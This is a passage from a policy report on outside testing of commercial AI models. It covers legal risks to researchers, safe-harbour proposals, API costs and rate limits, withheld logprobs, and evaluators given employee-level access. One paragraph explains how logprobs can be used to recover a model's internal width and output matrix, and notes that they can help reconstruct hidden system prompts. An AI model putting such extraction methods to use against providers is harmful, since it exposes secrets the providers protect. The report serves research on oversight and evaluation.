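One question in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard is whether a provider's terms permit benchmarking and publishing the results. Three of the nine providers passed. Of the six that failed, only Cohere has an explicit ban. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI failed because of their terms on competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. By elimination, the three that passed are Meta, DeepSeek and AI21.

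That makes one explicit ban and five possible ones. Researchers have openly published many tests of GPT and Claude models, including the 2023 GPT-4 study and the 2024 election survey, which suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic either don't interpret their clauses so broadly or don't enforce them against universities. But a company can start enforcing a clause more strictly without changing its wording.

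Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, although the company had the second-highest total on the scorecard. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes a Cohere usage policy that allowed deliberate stress tests and adversarial attacks, provided the tester reported any harmful output immediately. If the terms and the policy both still apply, researchers may run adversarial tests on Cohere's model but may not benchmark it.

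### What a breach can cost

Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer who breaks the terms. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice first, unless it needs to act sooner, and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. A company can fix software that misbehaved, but a researcher who was testing safeguards can fix the problem only by ending her study. If she disputes the suspension, the agreement allows sixty days for an informal settlement before binding arbitration, a delay that would badly damage a daily monitoring project.

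OpenAI could also claim damages. Normally neither side can recover indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaks one of the nine restrictions loses that protection. A separate cap still limits what she owes to the amount she paid in the previous twelve months. If she had spent $300, she would owe OpenAI at most $300 in damages for an accidental breach. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and OpenAI might argue that deliberate jailbreaking is wilful misconduct. She would also have to cover third-party claims arising from the breach.

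### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API under a clause on competing products. Abraham and Bucknall use the case to show that the risk to benchmarking is real. They say press reports at the time described benchmarking as one of the concerns.

The case shows that Anthropic will enforce such a clause, even against a prominent customer. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat independent researchers, because OpenAI develops direct rivals to Claude and is therefore the kind of customer the clause describes. Benchmarking was also only one of the reported concerns, and Anthropic might have acted on the others alone.

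A rival's safety tests are hard to separate from its product development. If OpenAI compares how often GPT and Claude refuse dangerous requests, it can publish the comparison, use it to improve GPT, or do both. The clause on competing products in Anthropic's commercial terms doesn't distinguish between these uses, although it allows Anthropic to approve exceptions. An agreement that permitted safety comparisons but barred training on the answers would protect Anthropic's main interest and let outsiders learn more about its models.

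### Researchers who lost their accounts

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney, an image generator, did so most often. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. Without dates, prompts or a count, nobody else can check whether the research caused a suspension or how common suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

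In one public case, the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney could produce images very close to existing films and artworks. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so he lost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked his credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote the paper that reports the suspensions, so this is his side of the story, but his claims are specific and made under his own name.

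It is even harder to measure how much research the risk has prevented. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions with people who had chosen to do this work, so anyone the risk had deterred was left out. Some of those who went ahead waited for others to go first, chose less sensitive topics or shared their findings only with friends. They compare this with research on social media, where, according to a 2023 press report, more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit.

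The documented risk falls mainly on people who try to make a model produce what its owner forbids. None of the evidence concerns someone who asked a model ordinary questions every day and recorded the answers. A drift monitor that tracks refusals is in between, because it has to send prompts that the model ought to refuse.

### Legal risks beyond the contract

A company can also sue under laws that don't depend on its terms of service. Researchers worry most about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

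The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) have become less threatening to researchers. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) note in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021 and that the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would avoid charging people for good-faith security research. The DMCA has exemptions for security testing. Many people have concluded that researchers now risk only civil claims.

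Xiao and colleagues think this overlooks fraud. Researchers often give a false name, email address or location to find out how a system treats different people. Laws on wire fraud and identity fraud could apply to some of these methods, even if the researcher has taken care not to enter a system without permission. They discovered the problem while planning a study of online age checks that involved disguises and various identity cards.

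Xiao and colleagues also count misleading prompts to a language model as a possible form of deception. Inventing a patient to test a health chatbot is not necessarily a crime, however. An older book on phishing argued that researchers don't commit fraud because they don't intend to profit from the deception, but Xiao and colleagues consider the question less settled. A tester can reduce the risk by opening the account under her real name and using invented details only in the prompts. The company may then recognise her, which is a drawback if she suspects it of treating known testers differently.

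### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two such promises.

The legal safe harbour would stop a company from suing or threatening researchers who work in good faith. The company would treat their research as authorised under computer-fraud law, bring no claim against them for getting round technical protections, and waive any terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The promise would cover research into any behaviour of the system, including outputs that the usage policy forbids.

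In return, the researcher would follow a disclosure policy like those used in computer security. She would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. She would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

That delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, but much less sense for a drop in quality. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, so a tester who had to wait 90 days would have reported each one long after the company reversed it. A policy for drift research would need to limit the delay to flaws an attacker could exploit.

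A company that has promised not to sue researchers can still close their accounts. Under the technical safe harbour, the company therefore commits to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer an appeal, and to reinstate anyone it has suspended by mistake. It also promises not to limit research merely because the results might be against its interests.

The proposal describes two ways to identify genuine researchers. In one, universities and nonprofit organisations approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institutions' own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan as this kind of intermediary for data about its social media users.

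In the other approach, researchers register their plans with the company before they start, using a form that lists the people involved, their institution, the API key, the timetable and any sensitive topics they expect to raise. If the company's filters flag the account, the company looks up the form and checks that the institution is recognised, the prompts match the plan and the researchers have followed the disclosure rules. If it still suspends the account, they can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

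Who judges a researcher's good faith matters as much as the promise to protect her. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed the company could lose her protection when she needed it. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of the legal safe harbour is that the company should not have the final say.

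No company can promise immunity from prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose, and only a government can create an exception. The proposal is also written for American law and acknowledges that it doesn't fully address the arguments against it.

### What companies have adopted

The 2024 paper compared the protections that seven companies offered:

| Company | Safe harbour in early 2024 | Appeals process |
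|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its own discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws in Llama 2, at its own discretion | None found |
| Cohere | No general one, but its usage policy allowed adversarial tests | None found |
| Google | None | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

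OpenAI had added academic safety research to its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal, which is the clearest sign that the proposal influenced a company. The scope remained vague, and when the authors emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policies treated research, they got no answer. Midjourney had an appeals process and still suspended Southen repeatedly, so such a process may offer little protection.

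There is less evidence of progress since then. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy that defines good faith, and a separate policy on publication and research access. But two studies from 2026 still call for protection that they consider missing. Davidson and colleagues want policymakers and research institutions to press for a standard "Research Use" addition to companies' terms, which would permit genuine research with appropriate ethical oversight. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith benchmarking. They see a tension in requiring companies to disclose changes while letting them restrict the outside measurement that could verify the disclosures. (EU rules contain a related undertaking not to retaliate.)

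Abraham and Bucknall suggest limiting this protection to researchers who disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. The non-commercial condition could exclude useful work, such as tests of other companies' endpoints by TokenRhythm Technologies, the company behind *API-TAIL*.

### Misuse, copying and load

Companies have good reasons to restrict what customers do. Someone who wants help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and the company can't verify this from the prompts, because a real researcher would ask for the same thing. The main safeguard in a safe harbour is that it protects only those who followed the rules, so a criminal gains nothing from it in court. This addresses the worry about lawsuits, but it doesn't help if the model has already given out dangerous instructions by the time anyone investigates.

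Registering researchers in advance deals with this better than asking customers to explain themselves after their accounts are flagged. Suppose a company's filters flag 10,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to researchers. If one in twenty of the other customers falsely claims to be a researcher when challenged, the company will receive about 500 false claims and 50 true ones. Only 9 per cent of the claims would be true, so the company would be unwise to accept them.

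Now suppose that 40 of the researchers had registered beforehand, but only one in 1,000 of the others had. The company would find 40 genuine registrations and about ten false ones, so 80 per cent would be genuine. Fifty cases are few enough for people to compare each plan with the prompts. For the most dangerous subjects, even ten impostors may be too many, and a company could reasonably exclude those subjects from the safe harbour.

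But registration would not have helped Southen, because the scheme requires affiliation with a recognised academic or research institution and he is an independent artist. A nonprofit could vouch for people like him, if the company agreed to accept its word.

Registration also creates a problem for monitoring. If the form includes the API key, the company can identify the tester's requests, and a dishonest company could send them to a better model. A university could instead keep the form sealed and reveal it only if the company suspended the account. The company would still get a plan written before the dispute began, which makes registration credible.

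The next concern is that a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, and a large monitoring project may look similar to the company. The election researchers put 12,638 prompts to the models they tested, most of them every day for 113 days, which comes to as many as 1.4 million answers per model. A filter that only counts tokens might well flag such an account.

Reviewing the prompts would clear the study of suspected model copying, because the researchers sent the same questions repeatedly, which is necessary for measuring drift but a poor way to collect training data. Small audits collect far too little text to copy a model. Gao and colleagues, for example, typically compared 250 answers of up to 50 tokens each. A company could therefore allow repeated questions and small samples without review, and require registration only when a customer collects a large number of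 different answers.

Verified accounts, where the company confirms the customer's identity, are less useful against copying than against disguised misuse. Anthropic knew who OpenAI was when it cut off OpenAI's access, and the two companies disagreed over what OpenAI did with Claude. Verification helps against disguised misuse because people have more to lose when the company knows their names.

Server load is the weakest reason to restrict testing. The election study's prompts average fewer than nine a minute when spread over a day, and a logprob monitor sends one short request an hour. Rate limits keep any customer from overloading the servers, and researchers pay for what they use.

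Independent review of suspensions has a different weakness, which is that a study can lose data while an appeal runs. A 30-day appeal would have removed more than a quarter of the election study's data and outlasted the 23-day B3IT study. A company could avoid much of this damage by blocking only the disputed prompts during the appeal. OpenAI already makes a similar promise for security emergencies, when it will make reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow.

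## Rate limits, prices, research credits and withheld outputs

A tester in good standing with the company still has to pay for every token and stay within the API's rate limits. For simple questions, she will usually run out of money long before she reaches those limits. Some other tests are impossible at any price because the API doesn't return the values they need.

### How the limits work

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens a customer can use in a minute or a day. Once a customer reaches any of these caps, the API returns errors until she has capacity again. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the limits are meant to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and control the load on its servers.

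Limits depend on a customer's usage tier, which generally rises with spending. The table shows the lowest standard paid tier at each company, using figures from late November 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic and from July 2026 for Google.

| Company and tier | Spending cap | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Build | $500 a month | 5,000 for GPT-6 Astra | 1 million |
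| Anthropic, Start | $500 a month | 4,000 for Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 million in, 400,000 out |
| Google, Tier 1 | $250 | Shown only in the customer's account | Shown only in the customer's account |

OpenAI customers reach the Build tier by buying $5 of credit and the top tier, Grow, by buying $500. Google's top tier requires $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait, and Google says it may refuse an upgrade in rare cases. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, new customers may start in an "Evaluation tier" with lower, unpublished limits to prevent fraud.

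Google also limits requests per day. In *Clarification on Gemini API Requests Per Day (RPD) Limits*, a post on Google's forum, Pasaribu asked for the daily figures and was referred to his account dashboard. A researcher therefore needs an account before she can work out how long a study of Gemini will take.

A high tier doesn't guarantee access to every model. OpenAI says some models have their own access requirements, and that a customer's project permissions or data-retention settings can also make a model unavailable.

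OpenAI and Anthropic apply their limits to a whole organisation, while Google applies them to a project. A colleague's large experiment can therefore use up the allowance and interrupt daily monitoring. The limits change quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI's lowest paid tier allowed 500 requests a minute for GPT-6 Astra, a tenth of the November figure, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At that time OpenAI capped spending in that tier at $100 a month.

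Requests can fail even when a tester stays under the published rate limit. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, so a script that sends all 60 at once could fail. OpenAI can reject requests when traffic rises suddenly, and it returns a different error when a model is overloaded. A tester should record the time and type of every error. If she drops the failed requests, her sample will contain too few answers from busy periods, when quality may be worst.

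### The cost of a daily test

Suppose a tester puts 1,090 questions a day to one model, enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent. Each question has 300 tokens and each answer 500, and the company charges $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. The daily cost in dollars is

$$1{,}090\times\frac{300\times4+500\times20}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx12.21$$

or about $4,500 a year. At 50 requests a minute, the test takes 22 minutes. If she kept sending questions at that rate all day, she would get through 72,000 of them at a cost of about $806, so her budget limits her far more than the rate limit does. The OpenAI and Anthropic limits in the table are also at least 80 times higher than 50 a minute.

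Spending caps can matter sooner. Monitoring two Claude models at these prices would cost about $730 a month, so a customer in Anthropic's Start tier would reach her $500 cap after about 20 days. Unless she moved to a higher tier, the API would return errors until the first of the next month, leaving a gap of about ten days in her data. The error has the same type as an ordinary rate-limit error, so a script that waits and retries would keep failing. Google may also limit Tier 1 customers to $10 of spending in any ten minutes. The test would cost about $5.60 per ten minutes at 50 requests a minute, but would exceed the limit above about 89 requests a minute.

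Answers make up almost 90 per cent of the cost. Limiting them to 100 tokens would reduce the daily bill to about $3.50. But a tight limit can create false drift, as the election researchers found when their 128-token limit cut off answers. Hidden reasoning raises the bill because customers pay for it as output. If the model produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the daily test would cost about $56.

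The cost also depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which would bring the original test to about $31 a day, or $11,100 a year. OpenAI halves the price for customers who submit many requests together through its batch service and wait for the answers. The batch queue has its own limits, so a large test doesn't use up the allowance for ordinary requests.

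The batch discount suits monitoring that doesn't need immediate answers, but the tester can't control exactly when each request runs. Batch requests may also go to different machines or software from ordinary ones. She should therefore collect her baseline and later samples the same way, and she can't assume the ordinary service is stable just because the batch service is.

### Agents and large sets of models

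Agents use far more tokens because they work in steps and typically send the whole conversation back to the model at each one. Suppose a coding task takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of

$$2{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+50)=2.55\text{ million}$$

At $4 per million tokens, the input for 300 such tasks would cost $3,060. Most of it is text that the servers have already processed, and companies charge less for reusing stored results. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text and 0.1 times the normal price to read it back. At the same ratios, the input for the 300 tasks would cost about $440. But *Same Request, Different Answer* found that reusing stored results can change an agent's answers, so testers should keep their caching settings the same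 throughout a study.

Rate limits start to matter at this scale. If every input token counted toward a limit of 2 million a minute, reading the input for 300 tasks would take more than six hours. Anthropic doesn't count cached tokens, which would reduce this to 15 minutes.

Some published tests cost much more. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a run of nine agent benchmarks on nine models that cost $40,000, and a test of GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 that cost $26,000. Few outsiders could afford to repeat either one every day.

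Adding models increases the cost more than the time, because most models have separate rate limits and a tester can query them in parallel. Monitoring 16 models with the 1,090-question test would still take about 22 minutes but would cost about $71,000 a year at the example prices.

### Two attempts at daily monitoring

Even a small daily cost can end a monitoring project. DailyBench, which Jacob Phillips built in 2025, used a version of HELM Lite, which Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) describes as a lightweight test of a broad range of abilities. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That comes to about $200, or 25 cents each time it tested a model. A full year would have cost $1,825, less than half the price of the single-model test above. A university could easily afford that, but monitoring has no natural end, so someone has to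 keep paying.

GardenBench, a newer grant-funded attempt, gives 16 models just over 100 short tasks, such as decoding a word, naming a bird from a photograph or reading a transit map. A complete run costs about $50 and takes up to an hour, so running everything daily would cost about $18,000 a year. To save money, the researchers ran most models daily but tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several other expensive models less often. On a schedule like this, changes in some of the most capable models will take the longest to detect.

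The short test also makes small changes hard to interpret. Over two weeks in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73 per cent and GPT-5.5 averaged 72, a difference of about one task. GPT-5.5 scored higher on some days. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that daily fluctuations may mean models get better and worse after release, but chance could easily produce the same pattern, and they found no steady trend for any model.

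GardenBench also counts an answer as wrong if it takes more than five minutes. Kimi K2.6 exceeded that limit on 8 per cent of tasks. The rule is reasonable for judging how useful a model is to someone in a hurry, but slower servers could lower the score even if the answers were just as good. Recording timeouts separately from wrong answers would show whether speed or answer quality had changed.

### Free credits for researchers

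OpenAI and Anthropic both offer researchers free use of their APIs. The table draws on OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, or more in rare cases |
| Topics | Responsible deployment, risks and effects on society, including alignment, fairness and misuse | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
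| Who decides, and when | OpenAI, every three months | Anthropic, every month |
| Models | Publicly available ones | Publicly available ones |
| Exemption from usage policies | No | No |

A $1,000 credit would pay for 82 days of the daily test at the example prices, or 33 days on GPT-6 Astra without the batch discount. It would have covered very little of the 2024 election survey, which cost about $33,500 in addition to research credits. It would more than cover logprob tracking, which costs cents or dollars a year.

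OpenAI particularly encourages applications from early-career researchers and people with little funding. Its credits expire after 12 months, and the company doesn't extend or renew them, so they can't support a monitor that runs for several years. They also arrive too slowly to help with an unexpected drop in quality. A researcher who has just missed a deadline waits about three months for the next review, then four to six weeks for the credits. Each of Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in 2026 lasted less time than that.

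OpenAI does not list drift monitoring as a topic, but on its grants site's application form it includes robustness (for example, whether a model handles the same idea in different words) and invites proposals on other subjects. A study of how refusals change over time would probably fit under misuse or safety at either OpenAI or Anthropic. A study of whether Claude has become worse at ordinary programming would have a weaker case at Anthropic, since it has little to do with safety or alignment.

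Anthropic says it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants, so a rejected researcher can't tell whether the company disliked her topic, doubted her method or had too many applications.

Neither programme protects people who test safeguards. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic says its enforcement team will act as usual when an account's prompts exceed its violation thresholds. Anthropic offers jailbreak researchers a separate bug-bounty programme, but only people who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process for an exemption.

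Anthropic also lets some researchers use certain retired models in special cases, at the normal price. The application form is separate from the one for the credit programme. This access could help with replication. For instance, if Anthropic agreed to restore access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, someone could resend the questions from the 2024 election survey and re-examine the unexplained shifts.

### OpenAI's offer to 100,000 academics

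In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger programme. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the company will give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access to its models through 2027, starting with 10,000 in the summer of 2026. Applicants must verify that they belong to an eligible university or college with a high level of research activity, and describe their research and how they plan to use the models. Each successful applicant can invite up to four collaborators, who count towards the total.

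Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reports that participants get a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription. That would normally cost about $2,400 per person, more than twice the maximum API credit. But Axios notes that the programme is aimed at people who use AI in mathematics and the sciences in general rather than researchers who study AI itself, many of whom want access to model weights and training data.

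The offer covers ChatGPT and the coding app Codex, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention API credits. A chatbot subscription is a poor substitute for them, because the tester can't control all the settings and OpenAI's terms for individual users forbid automated extraction of answers. Codex might be more useful. MarginLab already tests Claude Code through a subscription, and a computer scientist in OpenAI's programme could try something similar with Codex if her approved use allowed it, but she would be measuring the app as well as the model.

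### Depending on the company under test

A company that gives out credits chooses which outsiders can afford to study it. Even if it never rejects critics, a researcher who hopes for another grant may choose a safer topic or soften her conclusions, and nobody can measure how often that happens. Anthropic's policy is to give no reasons for rejections, which would also make any favouritism hard to detect.

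Credits, like registration for a safe harbour, can make the tester's account easier to recognise. Anthropic says it labels the accounts of close collaborators who receive an exemption. This is sensible for enforcement, but it would also make it easy to treat their traffic differently. To check, a colleague with an ordinary paid account could send the same questions during the same hours. At the example prices, a second set of 1,090 answers costs another $12. If the two accounts gave clearly different answers, the researchers would have to find out why before publishing anything about the model that ordinary customers receive.

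With independent funding, AI companies don't decide which studies of their models go ahead. Two Canadian research councils helped to fund GardenBench, for example. The $4,500 a year for one model is small compared with many research grants. Companies could also give credits to an independent body and let it choose the projects, which would help researchers who can't get a grant. But the companies would still see the researchers' API requests and could close their accounts.

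### Outputs that an API doesn't return

Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-token request to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter in 2025. They got a proper answer from 710, and many of the failures were rate-limit errors. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 endpoints returned them, or 23 per cent of the 710. Azure and Fireworks returned logprobs for 5 tokens, xAI for 8 and the other companies for 20.

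Logprob tracking is impossible on the remaining 77 per cent of endpoints. The percentage may be quite different for the models people use most, because the count weights all endpoints equally, regardless of use.

While monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues also saw GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter begin to reject requests for fewer than 16 output tokens, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025. OpenAI's own API still accepted such requests. The researchers discuss this restriction as a way for companies to obstruct their method, which relies on one-token answers.

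There may be a more innocent explanation. The error message refers to a setting called "max_output_tokens", which OpenAI's documentation uses for its newer Responses interface, so OpenRouter may simply have switched to that interface. The researchers don't report a cause. A monitor that kept requesting one token would have recorded only errors, but monitoring was still possible, though more expensive. At the prices the researchers assumed, an hourly request with 16 tokens of output would cost at most $1.72 a year instead of 14 cents.

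If an API fixes the temperature at 1, testers can't use B3IT, which monitors prompts with two tied answers, but they can still use the MMD test in its usual form. They can also run an ordinary accuracy test, but the answers may vary more between runs, so they may need to ask more questions.

Hidden reasoning also blocks B3IT, but testers can switch reasoning off on some models. OpenAI's documentation includes an example request to GPT-6 Luna with reasoning effort set to "none", but the lowest setting it lists for GPT-6 Astra is "low". B3IT might therefore work on Luna, if the model also accepts a temperature near zero, but it can't work on Astra while its reasoning is hidden.

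| What the API withholds | What the tester can't do | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Track small shifts in probability directly | Use B3IT, if the other settings allow it, or compare answers |
| Answers shorter than 16 tokens | Send the cheapest possible probes | Request 16 tokens and ignore all but the first |
| A temperature near zero | Use B3IT | Compare samples collected at a temperature of 1 |
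| Reasoning text | Use B3IT on a model that reasons first, or check how the model reached an answer | Score final answers and record the number of reasoning tokens |

The last of these alternatives relies on the provider's count of reasoning tokens, because the tester can't count the hidden tokens herself. A sudden fall in that count would be a useful warning that a default had changed.

### Secrets that logprobs can reveal

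Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues cite attacks that used logprobs to recover the width of a model's internal layers and the matrix that produces its final scores. Other researchers have used them to reconstruct a prompt from a model's output, which could expose a system prompt that a company wants to keep private.

The first kind of attack works because a model computes the scores for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers. For example, a model with three tokens might always give them the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. An attacker who collects the scores (2, 1, 3), (1, 0, 1) and (5, 2, 7) from different prompts can see that the third score is always the sum of the other two, and that the model therefore computes all three from just two numbers. A real model may have 100,000 tokens and several thousand internal numbers,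 but an attacker with scores from enough different prompts can work out how many internal numbers there are in the same way. Returning only the top few logprobs makes this harder, because the attacker has to piece together the full list of scores.

A change monitor needs much less information. It sends the letter "x" repeatedly and gets nearly the same scores each time, and those scores reveal almost nothing about the model's width. A company could therefore limit each account to logprobs for a small number of different prompts. This would allow monitoring and make the attack much slower, although an attacker with many accounts could still combine the results. The company could reduce that risk by offering logprobs only to customers whose identity it had checked.

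Open-weight models have no secret matrix to protect, because anyone can download the weights. A host may still withhold logprobs to hide its own system prompt, or because it has not built the feature. Chauvin and colleagues hope that customers will demand logprobs, especially for open-weight models.

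## Restricted releases and chosen evaluators in 2026

Testers can still prompt a model whose API withholds logprobs. But in 2026, American companies kept some of their most capable models from ordinary customers, so most outsiders couldn't test them at all. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting a few organisations they chose work inside the companies, with access to records that no API exposes.

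### Models for approved customers

In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In early June, according to Dawn, the US government ordered it to block non-Americans from its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening every user was so complicated that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including American researchers. Anthropic normally gives sixty days' notice before retiring a model, but this offers no protection against a government order. Fable 5 did come back, since the GardenBench researchers tested it that summer, but a daily monitor would have had a gap in its data.

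Shortly after the order, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. This restriction was also temporary, but it kept most outsiders from using the model when it was new, which is when customers most need independent results.

In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The same month, OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to the public in a version that refuses advanced requests about hacking, and let approved customers use the model with fewer safeguards.

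A researcher who can't buy a model directly could use a reseller, but the study of shadow APIs suggests she might get a different model. She could also switch to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once she has downloaded them. Dawn reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. The June restrictions can't explain most of that fall, and Dawn also mentions the rising cost of closed models. Open-weight models are excellent for replication, but testing one, such as China's GLM-5.2, can't show how a closed model such as Mythos 5 behaves.

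### What refusals hide

OpenAI's approach to Astra lets outsiders test far more than Anthropic's approach to Mythos does. A tester can measure Astra's accuracy in medicine or mathematics, and if approved customers get the same weights, her results probably apply to their version too. She can count how often the public version refuses harmless requests, such as a question about securing one's own server. She can also resend the same borderline requests every week to detect when OpenAI makes the public version stricter or more lenient.

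A tester with access only to the public version can't measure how well the model does tasks it refuses. Suppose she gives it 100 hacking exercises, and it refuses 90 and solves 8 of the other 10. Without the refusals, it might solve anything from 8 to 98 of them. The 80 per cent success rate may not hold for the refused exercises, because those that got past the safeguards were probably the mildest and may also have been the easiest. OpenAI could also change the safeguards for approved customers without affecting the public version, and her tests wouldn't detect it.

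An invited evaluator can compare the two versions. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version that evidently lacked the usual guardrails. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

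### Who tests before release

Companies invited outside testers long before 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says such tests help confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. Much of this work depends on the companies' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 as partnerships. The three without company involvement all covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose weights are public.

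A company can also stop inviting a tester. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release but did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the institute would also not get access to three models launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American authorities test the models before foreign partners did. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro when the article appeared.

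The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and it says it continues to work closely with the US government and both companies. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, the institute could also test it through the public API like any other customer, though too late to influence the launch and with the normal safeguards in place. It could not test Mythos 5.1 this way.

### What deeper access adds

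According to Brundage and colleagues, readers of a safety report usually can't tell exactly how the company ran a test, whether the result holds in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. An auditor who can examine training records and interview staff has a better chance of finding out, and can also look at risks that customers never encounter, such as poorly protected model weights or staff using unreleased models carelessly.

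Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. In January 2026 they judged that the best existing practice reached the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second level, auditors see more internal information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

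In September GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended placing evaluators inside AI companies, because the risks depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally. It argued that these assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators had too little access, too few resources or no influence on decisions.

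### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes more of the terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. METR can criticise the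 redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

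Security specialists quoted by Global Security Mag disagreed about how much METR's team could achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs considered it better than nothing, but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and inevitably leave some things unexamined.

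### Four pilots at OpenAI

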